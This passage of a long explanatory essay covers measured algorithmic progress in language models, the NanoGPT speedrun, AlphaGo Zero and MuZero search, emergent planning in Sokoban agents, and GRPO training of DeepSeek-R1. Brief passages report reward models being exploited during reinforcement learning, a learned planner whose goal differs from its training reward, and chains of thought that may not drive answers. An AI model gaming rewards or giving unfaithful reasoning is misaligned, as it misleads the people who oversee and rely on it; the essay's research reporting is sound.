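| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the small component changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose value depends on scale make up 88% of the total. The total is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year, but it is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small untested improvements or an error in the exponents could each account for some of the difference.

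Developers with small budgets gained far less from the same inventions. At 10^16 operations, the researchers estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they credit to hardware over ten years.

### The choice of reference

If an algorithm's gain grows with compute, its measured growth rate depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same algorithm but more compute each time. The measured gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at twofold, a growth rate of 0%.

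The 63% figure is correct, since an LSTM would need ever more compute to keep up. But this developer invented nothing after the first year, so a forecaster would be wrong to read the figure as a stream of new inventions. If compute stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts always saves a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate larger gains, one 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. If either is right, progress measured against a dense transformer isn't zero, and even more of the historical saving depended on increases in compute.

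Byrnes uses the same reasoning to call Ho and Besiroglu's 8-month halving time mostly an artefact of their method. A reader of his essay objected that their data include models from different dates trained with similar compute, so if the later models were no better, the fit should show no progress. The objection is correct in principle, but Ho and Besiroglu found the effects of better algorithms and bigger training budgets hard to separate.

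### How far the curves reach

The reconstruction's biggest weakness is that it extrapolates from runs of at most around 10^17 operations to a budget about 100,000 times larger, the budget to which the total of 3,360 applies. Anson Ho, whose own estimate the paper set out to explain, objects to this extrapolation in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale, which small experiments could not rule out.

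Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the exponents matter by holding the curve fixed at 10^16 operations and varying the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes made up most of it in every version. The finding that a few changes dominated is therefore more robust than the figure of 3,360, although both depend on the curves staying straight far beyond the measurements.

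The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. Better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. Its error signal also travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited it. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which hides some of the transformer's strength on long texts. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech, while several other teams have found that architecture barely affects the exponent.

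AI capabilities also kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. Gains that need more compute can't easily explain that improvement. Ho thinks better data is a more natural explanation.

### Data against method

An experiment published in September 2026 varied data and method separately, much as Beren Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 operations for each. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit. The newest was the recipe of OLMo 2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Because losses on different texts aren't comparable, the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy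 tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 operations, the newer data alone saved a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe alone a factor of 3.7. Changing both saved a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year. Here too, the combined saving was well below the product of the separate ones, which is 44.

This is consistent with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison begins after the switch to transformers, which contributes most to their total. They also measured loss on a fixed kind of text, whereas the September experiment measured test scores, and better data can raise scores on chosen skills without reducing loss much on ordinary web pages. In the discussion of Beren Millidge's essay, a co-author of their paper wrote that the paper doesn't claim that data must account for the gap in its total, and that it doesn't explain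 improvements in capability more broadly.

Small runs probably exaggerate the importance of data. A small model can't store much, so it matters a great deal what it is trained on. A large model has room for mediocre text and may learn something useful from it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps at low budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

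Small runs can also hide the value of better methods. Many architecture changes since 2019 keep very large runs from failing or let models handle long texts, and neither benefit shows up in runs of 10^19 operations. The researchers who ran the September experiment think the main contribution of model research may have been to make more compute usable.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. This didn't surprise the researchers, because knowing patents or code helps little with questions in ordinary English. Millidge's case for data rests on the same effect. He compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, and he expects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts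 from 2008. He adds that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn around $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. This is evidence that developers value the data highly, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), takes a position between the two. GPT-2's developers trained on the same text many times, and Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion. Gundlach thinks much of that saving came from using data better, with more fresh text and less repetition. He guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4. He agrees more with Millidge about specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

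### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five groups. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, have produced less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2-fold for everything they left out.

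The next group of advances made long texts practical. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, and on long texts this takes so much memory that the chips are mostly idle. Newer forms of attention store less with little loss of quality, and a technique called YaRN extends a model trained on short texts to longer ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers these advances very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.

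His third group is engineering for particular chips, where gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. He suspects that some estimates count these gains twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the extra communication between them, and then improves its engineering to get back to 60%. An engineer could call the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an estimate that also counts the new chips at full value already includes that gain. The remaining groups are better data and changes that brought new behaviour, such as reinforcement learning.

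He wrote the breakdown quickly and says he has no experience of training language models, so it is more useful as a classification than as a measurement. After readers objected to his first version, he raised his estimate for the core algorithm to 10-fold, from 3- to 5-fold. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that the Muon optimiser alone gave about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that several of these techniques appeared after the period his team studied.

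### A record of many small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun shows progress with data and scale held fixed. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Entrants start from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold improvement that averages about 4% per record. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records. Wang (2026) reports a further cut to 77.34 seconds in a June post.

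METR sorted the records by how original they were, with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about a 21-fold improvement, and deeper ideas for the remaining 1.5-fold or so. One early record cut the time substantially by adopting a newly released software library for attention. Techniques that entrants imported directly contributed 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Inventions became more common over time, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

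*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes made during one stretch of 2025. Ten were to the learning method and six to the engineering, and none saved more than about 4 seconds.

Gundlach estimated how many operations each record used and found that nearly all the improvement came from doing less arithmetic. Faster execution of the same arithmetic gave only about a 1.1-fold improvement, perhaps because the starting program was already well optimised.

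The yearly rate calculated from the speedrun also depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But many early records used methods that researchers had already developed since GPT-2, so Gundlach spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. An earlier version of his team's results implied almost the same rate, 1.58-fold, for budgets of about 10^18 operations. He calls the match suspiciously close, and the two estimates agree much less well for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover.

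A saving at 124 million parameters may not hold at larger scales. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the tricks probably won't. But Gundlach found that the overall gains at 1.5 billion parameters were only slightly smaller than in the original contest. Muon, the only invention among the early records, has spread furthest beyond the contest. METR notes that developers adopted it for two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Some small steps were useful only inside the contest, and nobody could have predicted from the seconds saved which ones would matter elsewhere.

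### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing budget as fixed build human knowledge into their systems, because that is one of the few ways to improve them in the short term. Then far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods overtake those systems. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the methods Sutton expects to win.

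The transformer fits this rule well. It contains no grammar or dictionary, and its measured advantage over the LSTM grew with every increase in compute. The speedrun, with its fixed target and fixed chips, resembles the conditions under which Sutton expects researchers to rely on clever adjustments, and it produced many of them. But Gundlach acknowledges some selection, because his team studied the changes that had proved most important, so changes that scale well were more likely to be included.

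The advice to rely on computation is less useful for choosing between general methods. Like the transformer, the LSTM learned from data, had no built-in grammar and improved with more compute, so a researcher in 2016 could not have used the advice to predict that attention would scale better. Kaplan's rule also relied on computation but divided it poorly between model size and training data. Researchers still had to find the better architecture and the better split. If the extrapolation holds, those two improvements reduced the compute needed at 2023 scales by a factor of hundreds or more.

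Data is the harder test of Sutton's argument, because paying doctors and mathematicians to write examples puts human knowledge into a system. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders wrote down specialists' rules by hand. A defender of Sutton could reply that the knowledge now arrives as training data for a general learner rather than being built into the program. If the benefit of curated data shrinks as compute budgets grow, as the work on filtering suggests, the twelvefold gain at 10^19 operations would be the kind of temporary advantage Sutton warned about. But filtering only selects from existing web text, while experts write material that the web may not contain. The September experiment also tested only public collections.

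## Search: agents that look ahead before they act

Sutton's essay favours two general methods, learning and search. The savings described so far came from learning. Search means trying out moves on an internal copy of a game or other environment before choosing one.

DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games, did not search. Its network took in the last few frames of the screen and estimated the points that would follow each joystick action, and the program picked the action with the highest estimate. It chose in a single pass, so any foresight had to be in the estimates already. This was enough to beat people at many Atari games. Go is harder, because a sequence of forced replies can decide who controls half the board, and a small mistake in reading the sequence reverses the result.

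### How AlphaGo Zero picks a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points on the board, plus passing) and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The probabilities serve as a prior, an initial estimate of which moves are worth searching.

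The search builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores the prior *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and *Q*, the average value of the positions found beyond that move. The program grows the tree by running simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ_b *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

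The first term favours moves that have worked out well. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. The constant *c* sets how much exploration to do.

This selection step ends when the simulation reaches a position the program has not examined. The program then expands the tree by adding that position's legal moves, each with a prior from the network and with *N* and *Q* at zero. The same pass through the network also estimates the position's value. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from there, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's value. In the last step, backup, the program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and includes the new value in each move's average. The value changes sign at alternate moves because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

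Take a position with three moves after 16 visits, and set *c* to 1. The square root is then 4.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network initially ranked A first. If that simulation reaches a bad position, worth −0.4, B's average drops to (5 × 0.20 − 0.4)/6, or 0.10, and its total drops to 0.28. A then leads, so the following simulation explores A.

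In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, taking about 0.4 seconds each move. In serious play, it chose the move its search had visited most often. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a move visited only once may have a high average from one lucky evaluation.

### A network that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and no human games. It played against itself, searching before every move, and for each position it stored the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual winner, *z* (1 or −1). Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

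(*z* − *v*)² − Σ_a π_a ln *p*_a + λ‖θ‖²,

where *v* is the network's value, *p* its move probabilities and θ its parameters. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is the loss from microgpt, with the search's visit shares in place of the correct next letter. The third keeps the parameters small.

If the search in the example had stopped there, the visits would be 10, 6 and 1, and the network would learn to give the three moves probabilities of 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The next search would start from this better guess and get further with the same number of simulations, giving the network an even better target to imitate. DeepMind (2017) describes the program as "its own teacher". The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network that guides it, and because the real results of games correct the value estimates.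 To keep the games varied, the program also added random noise to the priors at the start of each search and, for the first 30 moves, picked moves at random in proportion to their visits.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero learned to beat it within the first day of training. The next version, AlphaZero, used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

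### What looking ahead is worth

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of search at play time by entering AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, where it played the move it gave the highest probability. They used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while the network alone scored 3,055.

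Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000, though nobody has played enough games to check. Improvements to the network's design produced smaller gains. A newer type of layer structure added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

Even without search, the network came within 100 points of the 2015 AlphaGo, which used search, ran on 176 graphics chips and beat the European champion. But the network had learned to play by imitating millions of searches, so its 3,055 points are partly due to search too. The tournament measures what search adds during play, but not how good the network would have become without search in training.

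### Training more or searching more

A developer who wants a stronger player can use more compute for training or for search during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much one can substitute for the other, using AlphaZero on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at many points during training. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time.

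He then varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times more compute could search about one-fifteenth as many positions without losing strength. For example, a player that needed to search 150 positions per move could manage with about 10. Further training could reduce the search only until it reached a single position.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. Because training happens once and search runs at every move, more training suits a program that will play millions of games, and more search suits a single important match. Developers of language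 models that think for longer before they answer face a similar choice.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites the same steady rise in Elo with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. The ten-for-fifteen rate, however, comes only from Hex, on a board small enough that the best networks learned to play perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card.

### Learning the rules as well

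AlphaGo Zero's search needs the exact rules of Go to work out what position each move leads to. Most problems come with no such rulebook. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, learns a substitute. It has three parts:

*s*⁰ = *h*(observations), (*r*^k, *s*^k) = *g*(*s*^(k−1), *a*^k), (*p*^k, *v*^k) = *f*(*s*^k).

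The first, *h*, turns what the program has observed, such as recent Atari frames, into a list of numbers *s*⁰. The second, *g*, takes such a list and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next list. The third, *f*, supplies move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The tree search then runs as before, with *g* in place of the rules.

Earlier programs of this kind often tried to predict every pixel of the next screen, which takes a lot of computation and is mostly irrelevant to winning. MuZero's lists of numbers don't have to resemble the screen or the board. Training feeds the real actions from a recorded stretch of play through *g* for five steps and corrects the predictions of reward, value and the search's choice of move. The lists can leave out anything that doesn't help with those three predictions.

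MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best previous program, R2D2, which didn't use search, scored 1,921%. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of play and R2D2 on 37.5 billion. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience scored 731% after 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best program without search in the comparison.

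On Go, extra search kept helping MuZero even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. On Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well with one, which amounts to acting on the network's first guess. After training, the network seemed to have learned most of what search could add. Schrittwieser and colleagues also retrained MuZero's network on one game, Ms. Pacman, using a learning method similar to DQN's and no search. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. The experiment changed the training objective and removed search at the same time, so it can't separate their effects, but it is consistent with the idea that search on Atari helped mostly by improving what the network learned during training.

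### Planning that nobody built in

If a network can absorb the results of search, perhaps it can also learn to search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in an agent built without a planner or a model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent, which uses a design called DRC, repeats its internal computation three times before each action. Otherwise it learned from rewards, as a reactive agent does, over 250 million steps of play.

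Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the agent's internal activity at one square of the grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Across the grid, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

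These routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent began extending a short route, then switched to a longer one when an obstacle blocked the first. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

A probe can pick up information that an agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when they changed its own planned path, and in 56% to 81% when they changed a box's. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time for the agent's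 path and 4% to 32% for boxes.

The case for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker because it rests largely on examples of the agent abandoning bad routes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) strengthened it by reading the mechanism from the weights of another DRC agent. They found 59 channels (grids of internal numbers) that store planned movements, most of which each cover a single direction. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, which means they encode where a push will move a box. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, so that an alternative can replace it. Wiping the 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the remaining 37 cut it by 10.5%. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other agents trained from different random starts.

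The learned planner's goal differs slightly from what its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the path channels don't record length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to connect box and target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They regard the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The difference between its goal and the reward is harmless here.

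So a designer doesn't have to build in a planner, at least for Sokoban. But DRC's grid-shaped memory fits the puzzle closely, and its repeated computation gives it chances to revise a plan. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from an agent with a different architecture and from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Such evidence doesn't always appear. In one language-model test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), altering the supposed plan didn't have the expected effect, and the researchers judged planning unlikely there.

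### When the first guess wins

The neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained like AlphaZero, can look ahead and still not play the move it found. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network, running without any search, processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

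In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each of the network's 15 layers would have played in chess puzzles with one clearly winning line. They collected 8,648 puzzles, including some checkmates in two, in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The winning move was usually a check or a capture, often as part of a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

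The network still looked ahead in these positions. It represented future moves of the winning line, and these affected its output, but its last layers favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened that preference by adjusting the network's activity at one layer, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of puzzles, the share solved rose only from 88.6% to 92.4%, because the adjustment also made the network fail some puzzles it had been solving.

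The researchers ran the training search on these positions, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The training objective would therefore have taught the network the right move if the positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The network learned to play cautiously, which works in ordinary games but loses in these rare positions. Given enough simulations, the full engine still finds the winning moves, but it has to search longer because the network's first guess is poor.

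This follows from the selection formula. An unvisited move has an average value of zero, so when *c* is 1, its total is *P* · √*N*, where *N* is the number of visits to all moves so far. If the network gives the winning move a prior of 0.01 and the leading alternative has a total of 0.3, the search won't try the winning move until it has run 900 simulations.

### Where search breaks down

The search depends on the prior because there are too many options to examine. Go has about 130,000 possible sequences for the first two moves, and AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move in training, so it relied on the network to decide which few sequences to examine. Learning also takes much more compute as problems grow. In Jones's experiments, adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.

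Search also requires predicting what each action will lead to. A learned model can make these predictions, but its errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts 20 steps in a row correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that inaccuracies in the model may be why extra search helped so much less on Atari than on Go. Their model also predicts a single outcome for each action, so it can't represent chance. They don't apply it to games like poker, where a player can't see the opponent's cards and so doesn't know which position to search from.

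Errors in the value estimate are harder to notice, because search favors high values and so tends to find positions that the network overrates. If 100 moves are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate is off by a random amount of about 0.1, the best-looking move will seem to be worth about 0.25. Further visits correct this kind of error, as they did for move B, by averaging many separate estimates. They don't help if the network misjudges a whole type of position, because then every estimate beyond the move is wrong in the same direction. The rules of Go determine the result of any simulation that reaches the end of the game, but in the opening the end is often more than 200 moves away.

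## Reasoning models: language models trained to work through a problem

A language model produces each token in a single pass through its network, much as AlphaGo Zero's network picks a move when it plays without search. A model that answers a hard problem immediately must do all the work in very few passes. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each step becomes input to later passes, so the model gets thousands of passes and a place to keep partial results. Unlike tree search, this needs no simulator and no fixed rule for what to examine next. The model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, provided that training has made such text likely.

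At first, people got language models to write chains of thought by asking for them, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Developers train reasoning models to write them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pre-training rewards a model for imitating existing text, whether the text is right or wrong, so if a web page contains an algebra mistake, the model learns to imitate that too.

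Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which has the same objective but trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach has two drawbacks. Answers that people write often omit the doubt and checking that led to them, and a model that copies human reasoning cannot discover methods that people don't use.

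Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer people will choose, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works for politeness and clarity but is a poor guide for mathematics, because a judge may prefer a confidently written wrong proof to a clumsy correct one.

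*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a program can check the results of many reasoning tasks, so they don't need a judge's opinion. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks to set the reward. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and it receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't grade the steps in between. Guo and colleagues chose verifiable rewards for reasoning tasks partly because they had seen models learn to exploit reward models during long training runs.

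### How GRPO turns right answers into training

The algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has become the de facto standard for this kind of training, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

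*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G).

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A right answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers are right. If only 1 of the 8 had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

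All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so when a right answer includes a mistake and a lucky recovery, training reinforces the mistake too. The method relies on mistakes being more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so that training on many samples makes them less likely.

The full objective adds two safeguards against changing the model too quickly:

*J* = average over the group of [min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*_KL].

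Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range around 1. With an ε of 0.2, for example, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

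An older method, PPO, computes advantages using a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the language model itself, and the prediction is hard because a chain of thought may change approach several times. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation.

GRPO learns nothing from a question if all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that leaving these groups of answers out of each batch raised the score that training eventually reached. So did permanently dropping any question that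 the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

The model must therefore succeed sometimes before it can improve. Guo and colleagues sampled a group of 16 answers per question. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 15% of its groups will contain a right answer. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will, and nearly all the computation spent on that problem is wasted. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because every game of Go has a winner, so even a game between two very weak players gives the model something to learn from. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish and earn zero reward every time.

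In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this kind of training as a way to make data, in which a developer uses computation to find answers that pass a check and then trains the model to predict them. This description fits GRPO fairly well, although GRPO also learns from wrong answers. Patel adds that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

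### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company took a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. It prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and the reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and keeping to that format. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

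In the version of the paper published in *Nature*, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

The answers also grew steadily longer over the run, reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a smaller model. When its developers raised the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000, the average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Then both levelled off. The jumps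 suggest that the old limits had been cutting off useful work, but Guo and colleagues report that their final model still reasons for longer than it needs to on simple questions.

Guo and colleagues also report that the model began to re-check its work. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then goes back to the first step. They present re-checking as a strategy the model developed without being taught to reflect.

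Reinforcement learning may have made this behaviour common without creating it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two studies that found backtracking and verification in models before any such training. DeepSeek's account of its data also suggests this. The pre-training text included much mathematics and code, and therefore many worked examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose.

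A written check may also be less useful than it looks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could earn full reward with a chain of thought that had little influence on its answer, or one from which a reader couldn't reach the same answer. The paper tests the first possibility by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

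R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Its scores after each stage show how closely the results followed the training signal. The last column gives AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
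|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks only, from the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Automatic checks, plus a reward model for preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% |

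The last stage of training raised the model's score by 25 points on the preference test and by less than 2 on the mathematics competition. The developers used the preference reward for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit it. Making the output more readable also lowered some scores. The reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8% for the finished R1.

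### What reasoning training is worth in compute

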